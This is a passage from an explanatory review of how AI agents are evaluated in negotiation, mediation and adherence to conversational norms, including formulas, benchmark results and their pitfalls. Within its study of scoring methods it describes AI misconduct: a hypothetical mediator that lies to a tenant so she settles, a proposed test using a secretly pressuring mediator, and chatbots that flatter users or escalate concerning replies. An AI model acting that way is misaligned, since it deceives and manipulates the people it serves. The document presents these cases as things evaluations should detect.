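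Due diligence counts every decision equally, so an agent that matches the program eight times and then accepts a terrible offer scores 0.89 for diligence and 0 for the outcome. An evaluator should therefore separately check the decision to accept. The program is also greedy, meaning it picks whichever step looks best at the time without planning ahead. An agent with a cleverer strategy would lose marks for departing from the program's choices.

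Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4.1 scored near zero in Microsoft's original marketplace but scores 0.804 in the adapted version that Hua and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 scores 0.985 in the adapted marketplace and 0.702 in the adapted calendar tasks. Much of the difference between its marketplace score and the scores in Microsoft's original must therefore come from the changes to the test.

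Skill at one kind of negotiation may not carry over to another. When Hua and colleagues trained a small model on the calendar tasks, its score on them rose from 0.301 to 0.540, but its score in simulated job negotiations fell from 0.479 to 0.311.

Outcome optimality also doesn't count the other side's gain, so a perfect score for the buyer means the seller gained nothing. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent pushing too hard over a meeting with a senior executive could damage a valuable relationship. An evaluator of the airline's agent would first have to decide whose gain to count, because the agent serves the customer but works for the airline.

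An evaluator who knows what both sides want can define fairness precisely. In games where two parties divide a pool of items, Hua and colleagues list every possible split. They keep those in which neither party would prefer the other's share and no change could help one party without hurting the other. Each party's reference point is the best of these splits for that party. The training reward adjusts for how much a party could reasonably expect, but it keeps rising beyond the reference point, so it doesn't discourage an agent from taking more than a fair share.

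### How people feel about the deal

People can be satisfied with a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents based on its model Claude bought and sold goods for employees in a week-long office marketplace. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Stronger models negotiated better prices, but the people with weaker agents did not notice that they were losing out, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the loss.

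But people also want things from a negotiation that a price doesn't capture. Psychologists call these subjective value. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked negotiators what mattered to them, and in 2006 published a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, that covers four areas:

- **The terms:** whether the person is satisfied with the deal itself.
- **The self:** whether she lost face or acted against her principles.
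- **The process:** whether the other side listened to her and the procedure was fair.
- **The relationship:** whether she trusts the other side and would want to deal with it again.

In their tests, these feelings predicted people's later negotiating decisions better than the economic outcome did.

After a refusal, the questions about terms and process let an evaluator separate what the customer thought of the outcome from how they felt they were treated, as any satisfaction survey should. The evaluator could also identify a customer who got a waiver only after a humiliating argument. An evaluator who adapts the questionnaire for agents should specify whether the relationship questions refer to the agent or the company behind it, because a customer may never meet the same agent again.

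### When the user is on the other side

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, asked people how well they had resolved a conflict with an agent. The study compared 2,000 fully simulated conversations with conversations between agents and 290 people in the United States. In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something. For example, a health organization's agent could play down travel restrictions to prevent panic.

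The hiring scenarios show why reaching agreement is a weak test. Both sides earned points according to the terms. In one version, every point one side gained was a point the other lost. In the other, the start date mattered less to the candidate than to the manager. If they agreed on $110,000 and 1 June, the manager earned 3,000 points and the candidate 3,800. If they agreed on $115,000 and 1 August, the manager earned 3,900 and the candidate 4,500. Both outcomes are agreements, but the second is better for both sides.

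Cohen and colleagues varied five features of the agent, including its warmth and its transparency (whether it occasionally revealed its reasoning). In the simulated hiring talks, the candidate's personality had the largest effects. With human participants, the agent's features mattered more, especially transparency. When the agent revealed its reasoning, candidates gave lower ratings of how well the conflict had been resolved, probably because they could see that the agent was working against them. In the scenario about travel restrictions, revealing the reasoning raised this rating.

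Transparency lowered the points from the deal when interests were directly opposed and raised them when a mutually better deal was possible. But in both versions, it made candidates feel they had achieved less.

An LLM judge also scored the conversations, but its scores correlated only weakly with participants' ratings. In the travel scenario and in one about a sales agent, transparency raised the judge's ratings of the agent's truthfulness but lowered the participants' ratings.

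The individual effects are tentative. With five scenarios and five versions of the agent, each combination had only about 12 participants, and the statistical method estimated the effects' direction and size without testing their significance. Only 25 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study provides little evidence about the people most likely to argue. The gap between participants and their stand-ins is better supported because it appeared in several scenarios and on several questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether users feel their conflict with an agent is over should therefore ask the users instead of relying on stand-ins.

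### Testing whether a mediator makes a difference

A mediator deserves credit only for progress that the parties would not have made alone. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures that progress by simulating the same dispute with and without a mediator.

1. A search agent collects real public disputes from eight areas, including healthcare, business and law, and a language model rewrites them as fictional scenarios. In one, based on a hospital closure, the hospital's operator and a regulator disagree about emergency access, protection for staff and two other topics.
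2. Language models play the parties. Each has a private goal, a fallback if the talks fail, and 100 points divided among the topics to show how much each one matters. They argue until everyone agrees, someone walks away or they have taken 100 turns.
3. Yun and colleagues simulate each dispute three times without a mediator, and keep it only if the parties fail to agree every time. This leaves 40 scenarios.
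4. They make 14 variants of each scenario by changing one thing at a time, such as adding a third party, lengthening the history of the dispute or making the parties more volatile.
5. They run every version with and without a mediator. The mediator has access to the background and the conversation but not to the parties' private information, and after each turn it decides whether to speak.

An LLM judge then rates how far the parties agree on each topic, from 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues score each topic only on turns where the parties discuss it or change position on it, and carry the last score forward until the topic returns. In *ProMediate*, an earlier benchmark, the judge rates every topic on every turn, so when the operator and the regulator spend ten turns on emergency access, it also has to rate their agreement on staff protection ten times without new evidence. Yun and colleagues rescale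 the ratings from 0 to 1 and average them across topics to get a consensus score, S, for every turn.

Consensus gain, the main result, is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

$$\text{consensus gain} = \frac{S_{\text{mediated}} - S_{\text{unmediated}}}{1 - S_{\text{unmediated}}} \times 100$$

If a dispute ends with a consensus of 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, or 33%. A gain of 100% means full agreement, and a negative gain means the parties ended further apart than they would have without the mediator.

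Intervention timeliness measures how quickly the mediator speaks after consensus falls by at least 0.1 in a single turn:

$$\text{timeliness} = \left(1 - \frac{t_{\text{speaks}} - t_{\text{drop}}}{10}\right) \times 100$$

A mediator that speaks three turns after the drop scores 70, and one that stays silent for the next ten turns scores 0.

Intervention effectiveness compares consensus just before the mediator speaks on turn i with consensus five turns later:

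$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{S_{i+5} - S_{i-1}}{1 - S_{i-1}} \times 100$$

A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 scores 20. This measure has no comparison without a mediator, so progress that the parties might have made anyway also counts toward the mediator's score.

To validate the judge, Yun and colleagues had two people rate 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. They call the raters experts, but both were graduate students, supervised by a researcher with training in negotiation. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the students' average rating, compared with 0.37 for *ProMediate*'s method. Part of that advantage arises because the students and the judge both carried a score forward when nobody mentioned a topic. Even so, 0.82 is good evidence that the judge can follow how far two parties agree. It doesn't show that the agreement was fair or would have satisfied real parties,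 and Yun and colleagues list satisfaction, fairness and the repair of trust as qualities the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Quick interventions and useful ones

Each mediator took part in 600 conversations. The table gives the averages.

| Mediator | Turns followed by an intervention | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
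| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best mediator removed about a third of the disagreement that remained without a mediator. The two mediators with the highest timeliness had the lowest gains. They spoke after almost a third of turns, so they were bound to speak soon after any drop in consensus. Across the eight mediators, consensus gain had a correlation of −0.28 with timeliness, so speaking promptly was not enough for a high gain. Its correlation with effectiveness was 0.89, but some of that is automatic because both scores come from the same mediated conversation.

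The best time to intervene also varied. Interventions helped most early on, before positions hardened, if the parties were competitive or volatile. With three parties or a long history, they helped more towards the end, when a summary could bring together what had been said.

These results cover eight models, including the lighter GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Yun and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as mediators, and stronger models have appeared since, so 34.4 is not a limit for AI mediators. Small differences between the eight don't mean much either. When Yun and colleagues ran the unmodified scenarios three times, Qwen3-235B came first with a median gain of 55.8, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini with 48.4.

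Selecting disputes that the parties fail to settle unaided can inflate the measured gains from mediation. If a benchmark admits disputes that fail three times in a row, one that the parties would settle 30% of the time has a 34% chance of being included. Comparing a new mediated run with one of those failures would make even a mediator that never spoke seem to help. Evaluators can avoid this by rerunning the unmediated version after selection and using only the new runs for comparison.

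The formula for consensus gain also becomes erratic when the parties already agree on most things. If consensus is 0.90 without a mediator and 0.85 with one, the gain is −50, although little has changed. Yun and colleagues found that every mediator's gain fell sharply when they told the parties to be competitive and, surprisingly, about as much when they told them to put the other side's interests first. This instability may help explain the second result. An evaluator can guard against it by also reporting the plain difference in consensus.

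Simulated parties may also respond to a mediator differently than people do. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Read the Room?*, had seven models act out scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*. The models averaged about 95 out of 100 for keeping to an assigned style of handling conflict, but only 50 for adjusting to the other characters' words and expressions, even when they first described the images. A simulated party playing a stubborn character may therefore stay stubborn when a person would soften.

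### What other tests count as success

Four other tests of mediators define success differently, so a mediator could do well on one and badly on another.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six negotiations from teaching materials published by Harvard Law School. It defines success as the rise in consensus between the first ten turns and the last ten. Its judge rates the parties' agreement on goals, understanding of the problem, terms, tone and how to make decisions. Because tone counts, consensus can rise because the parties have become more polite.

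Whether a mediator helped depended on the parties. When they were competitive, consensus rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator and by 10.7 with one instructed to look for emotional and other breakdowns. When they preferred to avoid conflict, it rose by 17.5 points without a mediator and by 13.3 with the same mediator.

The judge also rated the skill of each intervention, and Liu and colleagues found no relation between this rating and the change in consensus over the next five turns (Spearman correlation 0.01). Consensus often fell right after the highest-rated interventions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some parties rejecting even good suggestions, and to the "constructive friction" that good mediation can involve when the mediator brings a hidden disagreement into the open. If they are right, the effectiveness score in SoCRATES penalises such interventions, because it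 also covers only the next five turns. Alternatively, the judge may have given high ratings to interventions that sounded wise but didn't help.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind PULSE) simulates 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final proposal. The simulated parties also rate their satisfaction, and an LLM judge rates consensus and the risk that the dispute will go to court. Of these tests, the risk rating comes closest to measuring durability, but it is only a prediction about a simulated dispute.

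*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures success in cross-cultural disputes by whether one speaker becomes more accepting of cultural difference, even if the parties don't agree about anything. It uses a six-stage scale that runs from denying such differences to being at home in several cultures. The main score, trajectory AUC, is the number of stages the speaker has advanced, averaged over the rest of the conversation. (It is unrelated to the AUC that measures how well a score separates successes from failures.) A speaker who moves up two stages immediately and stays there scores higher than one who gets there in the last turn. A second score uses the judge's probabilities for all six stages, so it can detect a shift too small to change the most likely stage.

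Lee and colleagues also asked six models to choose which of six turns to intervene at. The models were right 11–36% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The "right" turn was the one where the designers had inserted the conflict, so a model that waited to see whether the speakers would resolve it themselves was marked wrong.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) evaluates mediation of arguments on Reddit. Several models proposed principles for mediating each conversation, people edited them, and an LLM judge scored mediators against the edited principles. The study also simulated the users' replies. After mediation, these replies contained less hostile language and fewer exclamation marks but were almost as argumentative as before. This measure therefore counts mediation as successful when it calms an argument, even if nobody changes position.

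| Test | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | More consensus than without a mediator | Which party gave way |
| Liu and colleagues | More consensus at the end than at the start | Progress the parties would have made alone |
| Chen and colleagues | Every party accepts | Why they accept |
| Lee and colleagues | One speaker accepts cultural difference more | Whether the dispute was settled |
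| Li and colleagues | Sound principles and calmer replies | Whether anyone changed position |

### Whether pressure can buy consensus

A mediator could raise most of these scores by pressuring whoever is easier to persuade. Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit of $1,000. One mediator helps them agree that he will return $500. Another tells the tenant, falsely, that she would lose in court, and she accepts $100. If both parties clearly agree in each case, both mediators receive a consensus of 1 and a gain of 100. The second mediator may even look more efficient, because it needed to persuade only one person.

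The legal simulations offer partial evidence that consensus can hide this. Chen and colleagues gave every party to a dispute the same style of handling conflict. All scores except the success rate run from 0 to 100.

| Parties' style | Every party accepts | Consensus | Satisfaction | Risk of going to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating (seeking a solution that suits everyone) | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 | 19.0 |
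| Accommodating (putting others first) | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 | 16.8 |
| Competing | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties reached almost as much consensus as collaborating ones but were clearly less satisfied. They were also slightly less satisfied than parties with no assigned style, who agreed less often. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus". The problem did not show up in predicted litigation risk, which was lowest for the accommodating parties. People who give in are less likely to sue, so a low risk can mean either that a dispute is settled or that one side has given up.

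This evidence is limited because the satisfaction ratings came from language models playing the parties. When legal experts rated satisfaction in 50 cases, their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the model's (kappa 0.36), and they agreed no better with one another. The instructions also made every party accommodating, and nobody pressed a weaker party to yield. The simulations therefore show that high consensus can coexist with low satisfaction, but not how often a mediator would exploit this.

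Average satisfaction isn't enough to judge a resolution either, because it can be the same when one party is delighted and the other miserable as when both are lukewarm. An evaluator should report each party's satisfaction separately and pay most attention to the lower one.

An evaluator could test these scores directly by running the same disputes with a neutral mediator and with one secretly instructed to pressure the weaker party, then checking which scores differ. A score that is the same for both can't support a claim that a mediator resolves conflicts well.

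SoCRATES already collects most of what a better score would need. Its judge records the parties' positions as well as their level of agreement, and each scenario specifies how much every topic matters to each party. An evaluator could therefore calculate how much each party gave up:

$$\text{concession} = \sum_{\text{topics}} \text{importance} \times \text{share of the distance moved}$$

The distance is measured from the party's opening position to the other side's, and each party's importance values add up to 100. Suppose the tenant and the landlord also disagree about her moving date. The deposit has an importance of 80 for her and 60 for him, and the date has the remaining 20 and 40. If they meet halfway on both topics, each concedes 50. If she moves 90% of the way on the deposit while he moves 10%, and they meet halfway on the date, she concedes 82 and he concedes 26. The consensus score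 is the same in both cases.

Equal concessions aren't always fair, though. If the landlord had no right to keep any of the deposit, meeting halfway costs the tenant $500 of her own money. Similarly, a customer who demands a waiver that the policy rules out isn't entitled to half of it. The evaluator also needs a standard from outside the conversation, such as the law, the policy or what each party would get if the talks failed. Chen and colleagues check whether the mediator cites the legal provisions that human experts listed for each case. Their default model found 30% of these provisions unaided and 36% with a search tool, so a mediator like this one could easily overlook a right that the party doesn't know about and steer them away from it.

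Measuring durability requires evidence from after the conversation. The airline could track the share of refused customers who reopen the case, complain to a regulator or dispute the charge with their bank within 60 days. For the landlord and tenant, the measure is whether he has paid. A mediation service could ask both parties a month later whether the other side has kept to the terms, and whether they would accept the same agreement again. The second question matters most for a party who gave way under pressure, because by then she has had time to find out what she was entitled to.

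## Scoring conversational norms over long interactions

An agent can correctly refuse a fee waiver, and even settle the dispute, while ignoring questions, repeating itself or contradicting what it said earlier. These are breaches of conversational norms, which are people's expectations about how to take part in a conversation. A single breach is fairly easy to define, but it is harder to score a conversation in which the agent breached a norm in two of its 50 replies.

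### From norms to checks

The best-known account of these norms comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people who cooperate in a conversation follow four maxims. Speakers say enough but not too much (quantity), say only what is true and supported (quality), stay relevant (relation) and express themselves clearly (manner). *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reworded the maxims as requirements for a single reply and added two more, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence rules out rudeness and harm, and is close to what linguists call politeness. Transparency requires the agent to be open about what it knows and can do.

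Another expectation is grounding, which means checking that you and the other person understand each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) says that a model acting as an expert should do this before it completes a task.

An LLM judge can apply a norm most easily when it is written as a narrow question about one reply. In these invented examples, the airline customer has asked whether she can move her flight to Saturday and what it would cost. The refusal comes later in the same conversation. The last row is from a team chat.

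| Norm | Question for the judge | Compliant reply | Breaching reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does it give what she asked for and little else? | "Yes, for $75." | "Yes." |
| Quality | Do the policy and the booking support every statement? | "The fee is $75." | "The fee lapses on Thursday." |
| Relation | Does it answer her question? | "Yes, Saturday has seats. It costs $75." | "Have you seen our loyalty card?" |
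| Manner | Could she act on it without asking what it means? | "You would pay $75 today." | "A tariff differential applies under rule 16." |
| Grounding | If the request has two plausible meanings, does the agent ask before acting? | "You have two flights on Friday. Which one?" | "I've moved your 9 a.m. flight." |
| Politeness | Is the refusal free of blame and contempt? | "I can't waive it, because we didn't change your flight." | "As I said, no. Read the rules." |
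| Local rule: one-word answers to yes-or-no questions | Is the reply only "yes" or "no"? | "Yes." | "Yes, happy to help!" |

The reply "Yes" fails the first check and passes the last. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the general point that the way to satisfy a maxim depends on the setting, so an agent can't decide what to do from the maxims alone. The maxims also assume cooperation, but an agent that haggles for its user shouldn't volunteer her maximum price, even though that would be informative.

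The name of a check can also be misleading. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, give a yes-or-no verdict on each maxim for answers to questions from Reddit. They defined quality as sounding genuine and reliable, whether or not the answer is true, so the false promise about the fee might well pass. Two people reviewed the model's verdicts on 150 answers. They accepted 94% and 92% of the verdicts on quality, but only 51% and 73% of those on relation.

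Grounding checks need the "if" in the table because what matters is whether the agent asks when a request is unclear, which a raw count of questions doesn't show. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled grounding behaviour in conversations with Bing Chat and in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in a dataset where a person played the assistant. The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of turns, a third of their users' rate, but the human assistants' rate was also 2%.

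### Norms of one group or culture

Some groups have their own norms, which members rarely state. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models pick up such norms from a group chat. Each of its 38 scenarios has a transcript of 20 to 34 messages in which members follow an unstated rule two or three times, for example by answering bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. The model then writes one reply to the last message.

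Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each reply using the rule, one example that follows it and one that breaks it. It checks only whether the reply follows the rule, not whether the reply is helpful or polished. A model passes a scenario if at least two of its three sampled replies follow the rule. The table compares results from an ordinary prompt with results from one that mentions the chat may contain a local pattern or norm.

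| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions norms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

Gemini and Fable could work out most of the rules when they had a reason to look for them, so their low scores with the ordinary prompt show that they didn't use the chat as a guide to their own behaviour. The smaller differences mean little with only 38 scenarios. For example, GPT-5.5's score of 34.2% has a 95% interval from 18% to 50%.

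The scores are also low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model broke the rule when the transcript contained no examples of it. The scores therefore don't show how often agents offend real groups. The judge was also stricter than a human reader, accepting 29 of 100 replies while the reader accepted 38. The two agreed on 85, which gives a kappa of about 0.67.

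A higher score isn't always better. The 22 rules include never apologising for an obvious mistake and responding to bad news with sarcasm, which few companies would want an agent to do. An evaluator should first decide which local norms the agent ought to follow.

Norms also vary between countries. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people, which an agent needs to know when it gives advice, from norms that govern how the agent itself talks to a user. For example, an agent can give a guest bad advice about when to arrive for dinner in Sudan, or it can breach a Canadian norm itself by asking uninvited about someone's wealth.

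In Cheng and colleagues' method, a model writes 40 prompts for each norm, including some to which the norm doesn't apply. The agent answers them, one judge picks the norms relevant to each prompt, and another checks the answer against those norms. Gemini 2 Flash violated norms between people in 22% of cases when the prompt didn't name the country and 16% when it did. For norms about the model's own manner, the rates were 23% and 22%, so naming the country hardly helped there. These are first results from older models, and no experts checked the judges' verdicts.

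### What length does to a score

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaching a norm in each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns. The chance that a conversation of n turns contains at least one breach is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

If an agent breaches a norm in 2% of turns, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 18% over 10 turns, 64% over 50 and 87% over 100. If any breach fails the whole conversation, an agent gets a worse score just for having longer conversations. An agent that breaches norms in 1% of turns but takes 30 turns fails 26% of conversations, while one that breaches them in 2% of turns but finishes in 10 fails only 18%.

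The any-breach rate is useful for showing how many customers experienced a breach, but it is a poor measure of how carefully the agent behaves. The average over turns measures that better, though it treats all breaches alike and gives each one little weight in a long conversation. An agent that makes one false promise in 50 turns scores 98%, the same as one that rambles once in 50 turns.

Real breaches are probably not independent. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found signs that a user was dealing with a misunderstanding in 12% of turns overall, but in 30% of turns that followed another such sign. If an agent's breaches still averaged 2% of turns but had a 30% chance of occurring right after another breach, about 52% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one, compared with 64% if breaches were independent, so the same number of breaches would affect fewer customers.

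Turns from one conversation, like repeated ratings from one user, aren't independent evidence. To calculate a margin of error, an evaluator should therefore resample whole conversations, as Winiarek and colleagues do with scenarios.

### How much of the conversation to score at once

The choice of unit determines which breaches a score can detect.

| Unit | What it can detect | What it can miss |
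|---|---|---|
| Turn | A rude or false reply | Contradictions and gradual drift |
| Exchange | Failure to clear up a misunderstanding | Problems that span several topics |
| Phase | A required step that is missing or out of order | Conduct that isn't a required step |
| Whole conversation | Contradictions, repetition, going in circles | Where the trouble started |
| Repeated relationship | Forgetting what the parties agreed last time | Anything the evaluator doesn't follow for long enough |

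Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, scored the same conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. They simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression or mania, who talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns. Across 810 conversations, LLM judges gave scores from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour and 12 other qualities. A conversation's average turn score correlated with its overall score at 0.87.

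The average of the turn scores is a good substitute for an overall score when ranking conversations, but it doesn't show the order of events. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four typical patterns. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong early and stayed bad, and some went wrong and recovered. A conversation that recovers can have the same average as one that steadily worsens, though the second leaves the user in more danger.

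Concerning behaviour increased with the number of turns. However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and usually had several turns to do so. The increase shows how chatbots from 2025 and earlier responded to sustained pressure, and ordinary conversations may not deteriorate as much.

**Exchanges.** A judge that scores single turns may penalise an agent for answering a question with a question. Scoring the whole exchange avoids this, because the judge can see that asking "Which flight?" led the agent to change the right booking. *Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes a natural boundary for an exchange, in which a unit of grounding starts when one person presents information and ends when the other acknowledges it. The mediation benchmark SoCRATES similarly scores each topic only on the turns that concern it.

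Some norms require the phases of a conversation to happen in a fixed order, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing her booking. In *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026), a conversation passes only if the agent completes every required phase and finishes each safety-critical phase before the next one starts. In one real call to an insurer about a patient's benefits, an AI agent completed every required phase, but the call failed because the coverage phase started at turn 42, before the identity check finished at turn 52. The method records the earliest start of each phase, so a later correction can't hide a premature start.

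The call also shows why it matters how an evaluator defines the start of a phase. The insurer's representative didn't confirm active coverage until turn 80, well after the identity check. The agent had asked too early, but the transcript excerpt shows no early disclosure. An evaluator who wants to protect private information might start the phase at the first disclosure instead. Kulkarni and colleagues work for companies that build or test such agents, and they offer only two case studies, but the check is simple to apply elsewhere. For the airline, it could require the customer's confirmation before any change to her booking. τ-bench's grading doesn't check for that confirmation.

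*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well chatbots follow nine norms in opening turns and in longer conversations. (This is not the Huang who wrote the pushback study.) The norms include not flattering users and disclosing that the chatbot is an AI when someone seems to take it for a person. The opening-turn test has 969 messages, real or rewritten from WildChat, with about three checks each. The continuation test has 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply broke none of the norms but a later one did. At every turn, the model under test receives the real conversation so far and writes its own reply.

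Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate on opening messages, failing 13.8% of checks. Each message had several checks, so the model failed at least one on 32.2% of messages. In the continuation test, it failed 20.1% of checks and at least one check in 39% of conversations. GPT-6 Astra came second in both tests, failing 19.2% of checks on opening messages and 24.0% in the continuation test.

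The higher continuation rates don't show that models behave worse as a conversation goes on, because a check in the continuation test counts as violated if any of the model's replies violates it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the increase, but it could explain all of it. If Grok-4.7 had a 13.8% chance of violating a check in each reply, independent of its other replies, two replies would produce a rate of 25.7%, above the 20.1% it scored. The comparison doesn't show an improvement either, because the conversations also differ from the opening messages. Violation rates at each reply position would be more informative.

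The continuation test did change the ranking. Across 15 models, its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the opening-turn order. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, only slipped from fourth to fifth. All the models continued conversations that contained ChatGPT's earlier replies. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal problems that build up from a model's own earlier replies. (Tests of whether an agent gives in to repeated pressure also need several turns, and a later section covers them.)

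A customer who returns a week later expects the agent to act on what they agreed. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) simulated such a history by putting the same two characters through 40 social scenarios in a row. The tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, had a full record of earlier scenarios. As the record grew, they became less believable and achieved fewer of their goals, sometimes confusing the current goal with an old one. People in the same position performed steadily throughout.

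Replacing the full record with a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode removed the decline for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 and reduced it for Llama 3.1. But most of the episodes required no memory. When Goel and Zhu added five scenarios that depended on earlier events, the models stayed believable but their goal scores fell sharply, while people's did not. Current models may well do better. An evaluator testing memory should still include episodes that require it, because otherwise an agent that remembers nothing can score well.

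### Severity and repair

Weighting breaches by severity can keep a grave one from being lost in an average, but it also lets minor breaches add up to a grave one. If a false promise loses an agent 25 points and a rambling reply loses it 1, then 25 rambling replies count as much as a false promise, which few customers would accept. A cap or an automatic fail avoids this.

Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, use a cap for contradictions. Their program turns each reply into short statements, stores them, and compares new statements with old ones. In their example, an assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The later reply scores 0.80 for relevance, 1.00 for fitting the conversation so far and 0.05 for logical coherence:

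$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 1.00 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.615$$

The pass mark is 0.60, so the weighted average alone would pass a reply that contradicts an earlier one. The program therefore caps the score at 0.40 for any turn with a clear contradiction.

An evaluator can score a whole conversation by failing it for any grave breach of a conversational norm and reporting minor breaches as a rate per turn. Severity should depend on consequences, such as whether the customer loses money and whether anyone can undo the harm. The evaluator should decide which kinds of breach are grave and which are minor before seeing any results.

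The position of a breach is harder to handle. Shil and Samui's score for a whole conversation gives later turns more weight. In a conversation of 50 turns, the last counts about 134 times as much as the first, so an early contradiction barely lowers the score. It can even raise it, because the score also rewards improvement over time. Kulkarni and colleagues, by contrast, never let a later correction cancel a premature step. Their rule suits irreversible harm, such as revealing private data to a stranger, but it would be too harsh for a confusing explanation that the agent soon clears up.

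Evaluators should score repair separately from breaches. If an apology erased a breach, an agent could break norms freely and apologise, but if repair earned no credit, the score would give developers no reason to build agents that admit errors. Suppose one agent breaches a norm four times in 100 turns and repairs three of the breaches, while another breaches it twice and repairs neither. The first has more breaches but fewer unrepaired ones, so a reader needs both figures to choose between the agents. The evaluator should also record who noticed the problem and whether the repair came before the customer acted on the mistake.

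Automatic checks can unintentionally discourage repair. Shil and Samui's program detects when a user changes her mind, so it doesn't penalise an agent for contradicting an old instruction to follow a new one. But it checks only the user's message for such revisions. If the airline's agent corrected its own false statement about the fee unprompted, the program could treat the correction as a contradiction, but it wouldn't penalise the agent for repeating the false statement.

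Early breaches also matter because they affect later replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot's reply had reached 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and continued both the original and the edited version. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the edited version, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. The experiment measured the benefit of preventing a breach. Repairing one may help less, because the user has already read the bad reply.

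### What the judge needs to see

A judge that sees only the latest message can't detect a contradiction with earlier messages. Shil and Samui measured how well different evaluators' scores for whole conversations correlated with human ratings on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations.

| Evaluator | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest message only | 0.49 |
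| GPT-4o, full history | 0.61 |
| Shil and Samui's stored statements | 0.74 |

The history clearly helped. The advantage of storing statements is less certain, because GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and a newer judge might perform as well. Shil and Samui's separate test of different kinds of contradiction used only six conversations. Their program compares statements only with one another, so an agent that is consistently wrong about the fee would look perfectly coherent.

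A longer history can make a judge less reliable. Goel and Zhu found that GPT-4 gave inflated believability scores, mostly in later episodes. They added a checklist of eight specific faults, such as repeating sentences or ignoring a direct question, and deducted 5 points out of 10 for each. This helped, but GPT-4 still missed faults. In 17 of 50 episodes that it had passed on one checklist item, a human reader found that the character had recited its private goal word for word.

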